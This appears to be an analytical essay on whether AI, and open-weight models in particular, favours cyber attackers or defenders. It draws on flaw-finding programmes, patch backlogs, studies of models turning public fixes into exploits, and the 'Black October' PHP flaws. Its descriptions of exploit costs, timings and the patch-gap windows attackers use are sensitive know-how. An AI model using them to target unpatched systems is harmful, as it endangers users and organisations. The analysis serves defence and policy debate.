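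The model also takes the defenders' effort as given. A forum post, *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, argues that defenders usually respond when attackers improve. Accurate rifles made it much easier to shoot a president from a distance, but the Secret Service could change how it protected him instead of accepting more assassinations. Large technology companies probably respond to new threats similarly.

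Murphy and Stone doubt that most other organisations do. They argue that many companies spend little on security because they don't expect to be attacked, and spend more only after an attack. This may have been sensible when attacks needed scarce human experts. If AI makes attacks cheap, criminals can attack those companies before they increase their spending. For a company that looks for nothing and installs nothing, *x* is zero on the defenders' side, and every improvement in the attackers' tools leaves it less safe.

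### Why software is a poor guide to other fields

The downward half of the curve depends on defenders being able to cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this is unlikely for a warship that defends itself with missiles. Suppose each side fires the same number, each defensive missile has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its target, and every attacking missile that gets through hits the ship. If each side fires 10, two hit on average. If each fires 100, 20 hit. The defenders can't solve this by firing many more missiles, because the missiles would get in each other's way. Giving both sides more missiles therefore only helps the attacker.

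Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020) asked a related question about publishing research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, responding to a debate over GPT-2, a text-writing model. OpenAI initially withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse. Researchers who released similar models borrowed their reasons from computer security, saying that attackers would build such models anyway, that defenders needed to study them, and that secrecy didn't work.

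Shevlane and Dafoe thought these reasons often held for software flaws. Programmers can usually write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. None of this is guaranteed outside software. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only simple and complete remedy was to give up master keys, and someone would have had to change the locks in each building by hand.

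Shevlane and Dafoe would first ask what a publication gives attackers. It gives them little if they would have made the discovery themselves, or if they lack the skill and equipment to use it. The attackers who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the knowledge but not to produce it. Publishing a model's weights extends this zone to people who couldn't afford to train the model.

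They would then ask whether defenders already know about the danger, how many more people would start working on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it. Some knowledge doesn't lead to a good solution however many people work on it. The design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium, for instance, doesn't help anyone build a better bunker, and nobody has managed to make a vaccine for some viruses.

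AI misuse often exploits people's habits rather than flaws in computer code. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The scam exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and very hard to change. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it could require monitoring calls and could wrongly flag real voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They did not consider the other benefits of openness, which might still outweigh the harm.

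The good record of publishing individual software flaws is weaker evidence for releasing open models that find flaws than it first appears. The damage these models can do is to software, where good fixes often exist. But a software maker learns exactly what to repair from a published flaw, whereas a released model only gives it a way to look for flaws. A company that never runs the model learns nothing from the release, while an attacker can run it on that company's software the same day.

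### What one release adds

These theories describe how the balance changes as both sides improve, but a developer has to decide about one model in a world that already has others. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, offers a six-step framework for assessing marginal risk in such cases. An analyst identifies the threat, estimates the risk that already exists without open models, examines existing defences, looks for evidence of the risk open models add, considers how easily people could defend against that added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

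The step on existing defences prevents the common mistake of counting attacks that would be blocked anyway. Suppose an open model writes 1,000 convincing fraudulent emails and existing filters would block 950. The added threat is the 50 that get through, minus any that criminals could have sent without the model. The later step on new defences matters too, because criminals may learn to evade the filters. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research available in 2024 was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including hacking. That is a reason to doubt confident claims of danger, but it isn't evidence that release is safe.

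Shevlane and Dafoe would object to one use of marginal risk. They think researchers should ignore the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This rule guards against a series of releases that each look harmless because of the others. It helps a single company less if its competitors have already decided to publish.

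The 1,000 flaws can illustrate a marginal comparison. Suppose that before a release, attackers find 50 per cent of them and defenders find 90 per cent, because some defenders have better closed models. If defenders fix the flaws they find instantly, attackers are left with 50. The release then raises the share that attackers find to 90 per cent. If it does nothing for defenders, attackers are left with 90 flaws, 40 more than before. If it brings in enough new defenders to raise their share to 95 per cent, attackers are left with 45, five fewer than before the release. A release helps defence only if the share of flaws that defenders miss shrinks by a larger factor than the share that attackers find grows.

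Slow fixing makes this much harder. If defenders leave 30 per cent of the flaws they find unfixed, attackers have 185 usable flaws before the release and at least 270 after it, even if defenders then find every flaw in the program. If defenders find 95 per cent, the release would reduce the number of usable flaws only if it also helped them raise the share they fix from 70 to about 84 per cent.

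## Finding software flaws and fixing them in time

AI protects people from flawed software only if somebody repairs the flaws it finds. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in 2025, the finalists' systems together found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted. But contestants didn't have to persuade a volunteer maintainer to accept their repairs, or wait for a hospital to install them. In ordinary use, someone has to find a flaw, confirm it is real, repair it, release the repair and install it on the machines at risk. Results from 2026 suggest that AI has sped up finding flaws far more than the other steps.

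### Glasswing's results

Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets selected defenders use its Mythos models. About 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month, according to Anthropic's update of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model had a lower false-alarm rate than human testers. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

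Anthropic's own search of over 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview produced 23,019 suspected flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly at six outside security firms, examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 91 per cent as real flaws, but only 62 per cent as high or critical. When it published these figures, Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them.

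Anthropic expected that number to rise, because the programme was still young and maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details. It also thought it had missed some unannounced fixes. But it acknowledged that there was also a shortage of people to do the work. Maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. High and critical flaws took two weeks to fix on average, though that average presumably excludes flaws not yet fixed.

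Anthropic (2026) also keeps a dashboard that counts open-source flaws of every severity. These were the figures on 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Claude models suspected | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Flaws that the firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
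| Flaws that maintainers fixed | 629 |
| Fixes that users installed | Not counted |

More than half of the reports, 3,225, went straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some of them will be false alarms.

Maintainers had fixed 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, so this understates the share they will eventually fix. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted about 2,300 reports in Anthropic's public records in early September. Even if all 629 fixes were for those older reports, maintainers had fixed only about 27 per cent of them two months later. In the flaw-counting model adapted from Garfinkel and Dafoe, defenders who fix fewer than half of the flaws they find end up worse off whenever both sides improve equally at finding flaws. Open-source projects may be in that position for now, unless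 maintainers are fixing the most dangerous flaws first.

Human review also limits how quickly reports reach maintainers. A reviewer has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether somebody has already fixed it and write a report. In October, Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the 6,009 flaws that the outside firms had confirmed, only 1,862 had reached maintainers, who may not know about the rest.

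### Disagreement over the counts

Outsiders have had trouble checking these figures. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, called it "weird" that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has good reason to withhold them, since describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. It partly addresses the objection with a public ledger, where each entry starts as a hash, a short code computed from the details of the flaw. Anthropic can publish the hash immediately and the details after the repair, so that anyone can check that they match. This shows when Anthropic recorded a finding, but not whether the finding is correct.

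VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed in November, against 629 on the dashboard. Between early September and 2 November, the dashboard's count of fixes rose by 208 and the ledger's by 15. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, treats the lower figure as correct and calls the result "a staggering failure". But its researcher Patrick Garrity has found 442 published vulnerability records that credit Anthropic. Software makers usually publish such a record when they have a fix, so 217 is probably too low. Even by the dashboard's count, most of the reported flaws remain unfixed.

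VulnCheck's evidence on quality is stronger. Garrity compared severity ratings for the ledger entries that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Overrating wastes maintainers' scarce time by making it harder to tell which reports to read first.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had a worse experience. Anthropic sent him 45 reports. Of the 34 that he had made public by early November, he had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and not yet assessed nine. He confirmed a far smaller share than the 94 per cent that the outside firms confirmed. The difference may come partly from reports that did not go through the firms, and partly from the firms counting a bug as confirmed even when the maintainer sees no reason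 to fix it.

The ledger also lists about 1,650 findings as duplicates, more than a fifth of its entries. Garrity thinks that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in the queue. If he is right, rediscovery is much more common than in Ozment's figures for Microsoft, where 7.7 per cent of the flaws had been reported by at least two people. That would make a slow queue dangerous, since criminals could also find the flaws. But some of the duplicates may be flaws that Claude reported twice. VulnCheck knows of attackers using just two of the 442 flaws with published records, which could mean that the repairs came in time or that attackers had little interest in the others.

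In October, Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their own code and judge the results themselves. This avoids Anthropic's queue but leaves the checking to maintainers, who were already short of time. Publishing the weights of a model that finds flaws would add even more to their workload, because thousands more people could search the same programs and their reports would go to the same few maintainers. The maintainers could also use the model to weed out bad reports and draft repairs, but somebody who knows the program still has to decide whether a change is safe.

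### Owners who fix their own code

Repairs have been much faster where the people using the model also own the software. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025.

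Mozilla then tried Mythos Preview and fixed 271 flaws the model had found, in time for Firefox 150. Pesoli and colleagues report that 180 of these were high-severity, and that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April from all sources. They attribute much of this to the system around the model. Mozilla connected the model to its existing automated testing tools for Firefox, which produced test cases, removed duplicates, tracked each bug, checked the fix and moved it into the next release. An organisation with the same model but without those tools and staff would have had a long list of suspected flaws.

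In the first three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes repairs, other companies used it with Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this was fast largely because the companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. It didn't say how serious the flaws were, so the comparison with Glasswing is rough.

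Opus 4.7 was publicly available, which is encouraging for supporters of wide access. Open-weight models can probably do some of this work too, since GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks. These results support the premise that help from a model can lead to better protection, at least in organisations that can already fix and release software quickly.

Fixing more flaws also gives customers more patches to install. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its own patch count to keep growing for some time. The patches improve the software, but a hospital that tests every update before installing it now has more testing to do.

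### What a repair tells an attacker

Firefox's code is public, so its patch gap begins as soon as Mozilla's programmers add a fix to the code, which may be weeks before the fix is released. Working back from a fix to an exploit used to take experts a long time. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the fix that would have stopped it. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 known flaws took a month or more to exploit.

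Those examples come from *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of how much AI shortens the work. An N-day is a flaw whose repair is public but hasn't yet reached every machine. The researchers chose 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs the programs in web pages. They gave six Claude models the code change for each fix, but no internet access and no description of how the flaw's finder had triggered it. A model succeeded if its attack read a secret file that the engine should never be able to reach, and worked only on the unrepaired version.

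Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the 18 flaws. The first took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two, and the older models built one or none. The median time between the fix for one of these flaws becoming visible and Mozilla releasing it was 19 days.

The researchers ran a second test to see whether the models could do this without source code, which Microsoft keeps secret for Windows. For each of 21 flaws in the core of Windows, they gave the models the compiled program files from before and after the update, Microsoft's short public notice, and standard analysis tools. Mythos Preview built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user account full control of the computer. The computing for all eight cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. None of the other models succeeded.

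Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those, and it built a complete exploit for one. Xiao and colleagues think the ratings reflect what human researchers can do, and that the ratings may need to change. A company that uses them to decide which updates can wait could be making the wrong choices.

These exploits were not complete attacks. The Firefox engine ran by itself, without the browser's other protections, and the Windows flaws help only an attacker who already has some access to the machine. Criminals would still have to find victims, reach them and avoid detection. In June, Mythos Preview was available only to vetted users, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards on its public models for the test, so the study showed what attackers could do if they had such a model.

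### An open-weight model against Firefox

By October, a model that anyone could download was able to do similar work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI with GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had published in August. The researchers tested it on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, the model had only the information that was public on the day of release, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It had up to 48 hours.

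It succeeded against all six. In each case it built a web page that could take a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. An attacker could use this to steal saved passwords or the data that keeps someone logged in to a website. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. The researchers worked offline, so no real user was at risk.

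The $1,000 covers one more attack once the preparation is done. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment and running early trials, or about $17,000 for each of the six versions. That would deter a lone amateur but not a successful ransomware gang. The average would fall with each further version a gang attacked, and if one group published its preparations, others could avoid most of the expense.

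GLM-5.3's six successes out of six can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's eight out of 18, because the two tests set different tasks. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to exploit each particular flaw, whereas GLM-5.3 could use any visible repair that gave it a way in. If a version leaves 20 repairs visible and each offers an independent 10 per cent chance of a working exploit, the chance that at least one works is about 88 per cent. By publishing more repairs, Mozilla therefore also gives attackers more clues to use until the next release.

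Visible repairs alone were not enough to attack the latest versions of Firefox. Every successful attack on those versions also used a separate, undisclosed flaw to get past the browser's normal protections. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159, released on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. Research with an open-weight model therefore also led to a repair that protects Firefox users, though this took researchers with a large budget who chose to report what they had found.

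Epoch also spent around $100,000 trying the same approach on Google's Chrome browser, without success. Chrome may be harder to attack, but Epoch doesn't consider the failure strong evidence that it is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Still, the failure is a reason not to assume that GLM-5.3 can break into any program whose repairs are public.

Epoch paid for access to GLM-5.3 through companies that host it, including Z.ai, and described the task as a security exercise. None of the companies refused or intervened, and no other safeguard stopped the work. A company that hosts an open-weight model could in principle monitor its customers, much as the developer of a closed model does. Better monitoring might have caught Epoch's researchers, but it would not catch a gang that ran the model on its own hardware.

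Epoch does not say whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall, and its experiment measured only one side. Judging the balance would also require measuring how many flaws Mozilla and others could find and fix with GLM-5.3, and how many of those flaws attackers would otherwise have exploited.

The expert poll that Zhang cites, in which opinion leaned towards attackers, comes from Potter and colleagues (2025). *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work for the view that AI agents will help attackers more than defenders. The poll came before Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, so it reflects what the experts expected rather than what these models have done. Zhuo and colleagues nonetheless want defenders to build attacking agents of their own, keep them inside monitored test networks, and use what they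 learn to train other agents that can only defend.

### Organisations that update slowly

Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox partly because it downloads updates automatically and the user only has to restart it, which makes it close to the best case for defenders. Windows computers in a well-run company take longer to update. Microsoft's automatic update service for businesses typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90 per cent of a company's machines, and it doesn't force a machine to restart until day 11. Factory control systems and medical devices can take far longer, because their owners can stop them only at set times or because only the manufacturer can change the software.

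Many ordinary businesses fall in between. Murphy and Stone call them "trailing-edge organisations", meaning they depend on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to install updates promptly. They cite a 2025 British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, such as a code from a phone as well as a password, and 19 per cent had given any staff security training in the past year. Some businesses without an update policy will have computers that update themselves, so the 32 per cent figure probably exaggerates the problem for browsers. The figure is more worrying for the specialised programs that a business runs on its own servers.

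Until now, these organisations have had some protection because skilled attackers have been scarce. But if an exploit costs $1,000 and takes a day or two to build, even a small manufacturer may be worth attacking. Zhuo and colleagues expect obscure or poorly maintained programs to become worthwhile targets too. Attackers used to ignore these programs because each had too few users to justify the effort.

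Murphy and Stone therefore think slow organisations will need to do more than catch up with what the best-defended companies do today. A two-week update policy was reasonable when most exploits took a month, but it is much less useful against an attacker who has an exploit before the update comes out.

The organisations also don't suffer all the harm caused by their delays. If criminals steal a company's customer records, the customers suffer much of the harm, and the company is rarely liable for it. Murphy and Stone see this as one reason companies may rationally spend too little on security. An open-weight model that made security work cheaper would help somewhat, but it wouldn't give such a company a reason to do the work.

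Even an owner who wants to update may have to wait for someone else. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, encryption software used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have repaired it, but wolfSSL is built into other companies' products, so each company has to add the repair to its own software and then get it to its customers. Anthropic counts a flaw like this as fixed on its dashboard as soon as the maintainers release the repair.

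### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to release and install updates sooner. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Let *R* be the number of days between a repair becoming visible and its release, *I* the further days before a user installs it, and *E* the days an attacker needs to build an exploit. The user is exposed for *R* + *I* − *E* days. If *E* is half a day, as in Epoch's fastest attempt, and *R* is 19 days, the median that Xiao and colleagues found, a person who installs updates at once (*I* = 0) is exposed for 18.5 days. Shortening *R* to seven days cuts that to 6.5 days.

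A business that takes two weeks to install updates gains less. Its exposure falls from 32.5 days to 20.5, and most of the remaining time is outside the software maker's control. Faster releases also leave less time for testing, and organisations that have suffered from a bad update have reason to delay the next one.

Software makers can also keep repairs private until they are ready to release them, as Ament and colleagues recommend. This would remove the wait between a visible repair and its release, which GLM-5.3 exploited. But in open-source projects, fewer people could review the most sensitive changes before release, and volunteers outside a trusted group could not help with them. Secrecy also would not protect people who install the update late, because a model can find the repaired flaw by studying the finished program, as Anthropic's Windows test shows. Epoch has not tested whether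 open-weight models can do this yet, but it expects the threat to grow as they improve.

Epoch's researchers also advise against publishing fixes together when an attacker could combine the flaws they repair. Publishing them separately makes it harder to build an attack from a single batch of changes, but leaves one of the flaws in place for longer.

AI already drafts repairs that could help clear the backlog of unrepaired flaws, and Claude Security's customers have shown that companies can use such drafts fairly quickly. But each draft still needs a reviewer who understands the program. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million Anthropic fund to help secure open-source software. Divided equally among the 680 projects to which Anthropic had reported flaws by November, the fund would provide about $51,000 each,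 less than an experienced security engineer earns in a year in the United States. Paying maintainers is probably the cheapest way to turn more of the existing reports into repairs, but keeping up with the rate at which AI now finds flaws would take much more money than this.

Programmers can also prevent many flaws. Xiao and colleagues suggest rewriting the most important components in languages such as Rust, which rule out most memory errors. About two-thirds of the individual flaws with public vulnerability records listed on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors. That share may be higher than in software generally, because memory errors often crash a program, which makes them easy for a model to confirm. The other third includes flaws that let attackers use forged certificates or get around a login page, and a programmer can introduce these just as easily in Rust.

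Rewriting is slow and expensive. A large program can contain millions of lines of code, and the new version has to reproduce behaviour that other software depends on, including undocumented behaviour. AI could do much of the translation, but people would still have to test the result and maintain both versions during the changeover. Xiao and colleagues also suggest protections in the processor and the operating system that block whole families of exploits, even when the flaws remain. These cost less than rewriting a program, but older machines may not support them.

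Organisations that will always update late benefit more from measures that don't depend on any one fix. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second login step and thorough records of network activity. These take staff time and can make systems less convenient, but an organisation can start on them without waiting for a manufacturer to supply a fix.

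## What followed the open release of a model with advanced hacking ability

At the end of August 2026, after a two-week delay, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Anyone could then download a model that builds exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged in April to be too dangerous for general release. The months since are the closest thing to a direct test of the self-correction claim, but they are a poor test because closed models also kept improving, and both attackers and defenders were using them.

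### How capable GLM-5.3 is

On 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). CAISI put it about four months behind the best American models, including some available only to vetted users.

Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, where Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived." On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least this much about half the time, so the test doesn't show that either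 model is better.

Anthropic also ran an internal test in which a model has to take control of a running program. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent of 100 randomly chosen tasks and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent, while the other open-weight models scored zero. With so few successes, GLM-5.3's true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 per cent, but the exact rate matters less than the contrast with zero. When CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, it never managed to run code of its own choosing. Open-weight models therefore went from no successes to some less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

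Anthropic's figures broadly match CAISI's, though they deserve some suspicion because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants governments to test models like this one. They are also awkward for Anthropic, since they show a free model nearly equalling a product it restricts. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

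Z.ai developed this hacking ability without building a new base model. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the further training given to a finished base model, and describes the hacking ability as "emergent". But Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Still, Z.ai writes that the ability grew faster than the company expected. If so, a developer may not know how dangerous its next model will be until training is well under way.

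Anthropic's researchers also worked alongside the model. In one session, with less than an hour of human attention spread over a day, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two flaws that were already public into a working exploit. This took eight hours and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, plus 20 minutes of a researcher's time. The price doesn't include the expertise of the researcher, who knew which two flaws to supply. Ahmed points out that the full model needs a lot of computing power, which limits who can run it, but the Flash result suggests this barrier is lower for attacks on known flaws.

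GLM-5.3 remains well behind the newest closed models at complete attacks, although the models were not tested on identical sets of scenarios. It finished three of Irregular's 13 scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra finished nine of ten in a separate assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon finished all 12 of its scenarios, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*.

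Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security reports that in roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, code the model had memorised in training contributed to the answer. A model that has memorised the original program can spot a change to it, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that was there from the start. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it may not distort comparisons between models much, but it could make all of them look better at finding previously unknown flaws than they are.

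Both Anthropic and Irregular found that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak.

### What people had predicted

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, it expected abilities like those of the Mythos Preview model to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. "The fallout—for economies, public safety, and national security—could be severe," it wrote. Three days later Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that if criminals or hostile states got the model, "it would be an actual disaster". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that "it would be chaos", with attackers gaining zero-days for nearly all the world's software.

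The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who collected these quotations, had taken the other side from the beginning. In his April post on Interconnects, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he nevertheless conceded that the danger to computer systems was "far more tangible" than earlier fears about open models. In early October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos openly, "it seems like the world would have been more or less fine". He thought incidents would have clearly increased, but that the increase would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

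Two security specialists had made more specific forecasts. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, predicted that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months, according to HumanXAI (2026). After that, he warned, every ransomware group would be able to find and use flaws without leaving traces for the police. In July, Joshua Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the emergency had already begun. He thought that no single task, such as finding flaws, often held criminals up, but that AI agents running on the criminals' own machines could help with many tasks at once. One person, he argued, could manage a team of agents that broke into networks and spread through them.

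Stamos was about right on timing, at least for building exploits. His forecast about ransomware groups is much harder to check, partly because he predicted they would leave no traces. If Saxe is right, the harm may show up as more break-ins of familiar kinds, without a surge in zero-days. It may also have started with GLM-5.2 in June, in which case a count that starts in August starts too late.

Lambert wrote that his opponents had made a falsifiable prediction that open-weight models would cripple computer infrastructure on a scale not seen before. The April statements he quotes are vaguer. Anthropic said the fallout "could be severe", which a few quiet months can't refute, and Wiblin did not say what would count as a disaster. Lambert acknowledged that critics had raised this objection and replied that how people hear a warning matters too, which is a fair complaint about public debate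 but a poor way to judge whether a forecast was right.

His claim is about a release in April, but his evidence comes from a release in August. In between, Glasswing's members had nearly five months with Mythos, the stronger model. Mozilla, for instance, used it to find and fix flaws in Firefox. If criminals had also had Mythos in April, they could have searched for the same flaws before most users had the fixes. So even if GLM-5.3 does little harm, releasing Mythos openly in April might have done much more.

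This objection is weaker for unrepaired software. Open-source maintainers had fixed only a small share of the flaws Anthropic reported, so the head start made little difference for much of that software. If attackers don't attack those programs for a year, that will be evidence for Lambert's view. Five weeks was too soon to tell, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool and victims often take months to notice a break-in.

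### What Lambert kept and withdrew

By 30 October, when Lambert published *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), a series of alarming disclosures had made his earlier post look complacent to many readers. He still "largely" stood by that post but was now "nervous about it", and he stressed that he was not a security expert.

He withdrew the word "fine". He now expected the software industry to be forced into a new way of working, which would be expensive and difficult. He wrote that he should have given more credit to those in the AI safety community who had discussed this reasonably as a new period of instability. He thought "fine" might still suit people who had always expected trouble from AI, but that it understated the problem to everyone else.

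Lambert still thought people would muddle through, and he described open models as "providing balance" between attack and defence. He also still doubted that a working exploit amounts to a disaster. He noted that in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, an attacker would still have had to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. He drew the important line between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing, and he thought the world was still on the safer side of it.

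He concedes less than the title of his post suggests, but the concession changes what he has to defend. "More or less fine" implied that little would happen. A painful transition that people survive could still include a great deal of harm, and open models could help attackers more than defenders for a year or two. This position is close to Baloo's forecast and far from the claim that open release corrects its own harms.

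### The PHP flaws

The phrase "Black October" spread online after several serious security flaws were disclosed within a few days. The most important were two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70 per cent of the websites whose language outsiders can identify. The flaws could let an attacker take control of a web server, and PHP's maintainers announced an emergency update on 20 October. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* reports that the US National Security Agency urged website owners to install the update at once or take their sites offline until they could. Many owners, including governments, followed this advice.

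Defenders using AI found the flaws. Sundararajan explains in *Black October* that the AI security company Calif used OpenAI's models, while Wiz, a security company owned by Google, used its own. People had suggested as early as 2004 that such an attack might be possible, but nobody could make one work. That two groups found the flaws independently suggests that criminals with similar tools might soon have found them too. In Rescorla's terms, the chance of rediscovery was high, which strengthens the case for having announced the flaws.

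The announcement still went badly. The maintainers gave website owners 18 hours' notice to prepare, but someone accidentally released a video demonstrating the flaw, and others used AI to work out how to exploit it. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that a security company then published its version of the fix six hours early. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions.

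Some attempts may have come even earlier. UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026) reports Prince's claim that thousands of users were trying to exploit the flaws ten hours before the official announcement. If he meant the release of the fix, they could have learned about the flaws from the leak. If he meant the first public warning, some attackers already knew about the flaws, and this was a true zero-day attack. That would be far more worrying, because attackers would have kept pace with the defenders' best models.

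Attempts also don't always lead to break-ins, because Cloudflare can block many of them for the websites it protects. Some of the traffic may have come from researchers checking who was vulnerable. The visible disruption came largely from owners who took their own sites down. In *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*, published in The Straits Times on 23 October, Reuters saw "tentative evidence" in the PHP case that disclosing more flaws doesn't automatically lead to more successful attacks.

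The episode gives little support to either side of the debate over open weights. The finders used OpenAI's closed models and Wiz's in-house ones, so the month's biggest defensive success did not clearly depend on an open model. No one has shown which AI the attackers used to reconstruct the exploit. It might have been an open-weight model, but a closed one might also have done it, since analysing a leaked flaw looks much like legitimate defensive work.

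The repair also relied heavily on a few people. A team led by OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme developed the fixes, but the first patch did not cover older versions of PHP that many sites still use. Volunteers such as the Czech programmer Ondřej Surý supplied updates for those versions.

### Other incidents in the same weeks

The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* points out that the incidents people grouped as Black October differed greatly in nature, scale and timing. Some were flaws that defenders had found and fixed, and others were break-ins. HeadTopics' late November retrospective, *Black October Highlights Critical Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in Modern Enterprise Security*, described a third kind, in which attackers reached companies through software those companies had neither written nor managed.

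| Incident | AI's part | Open-weight models' part | Harm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
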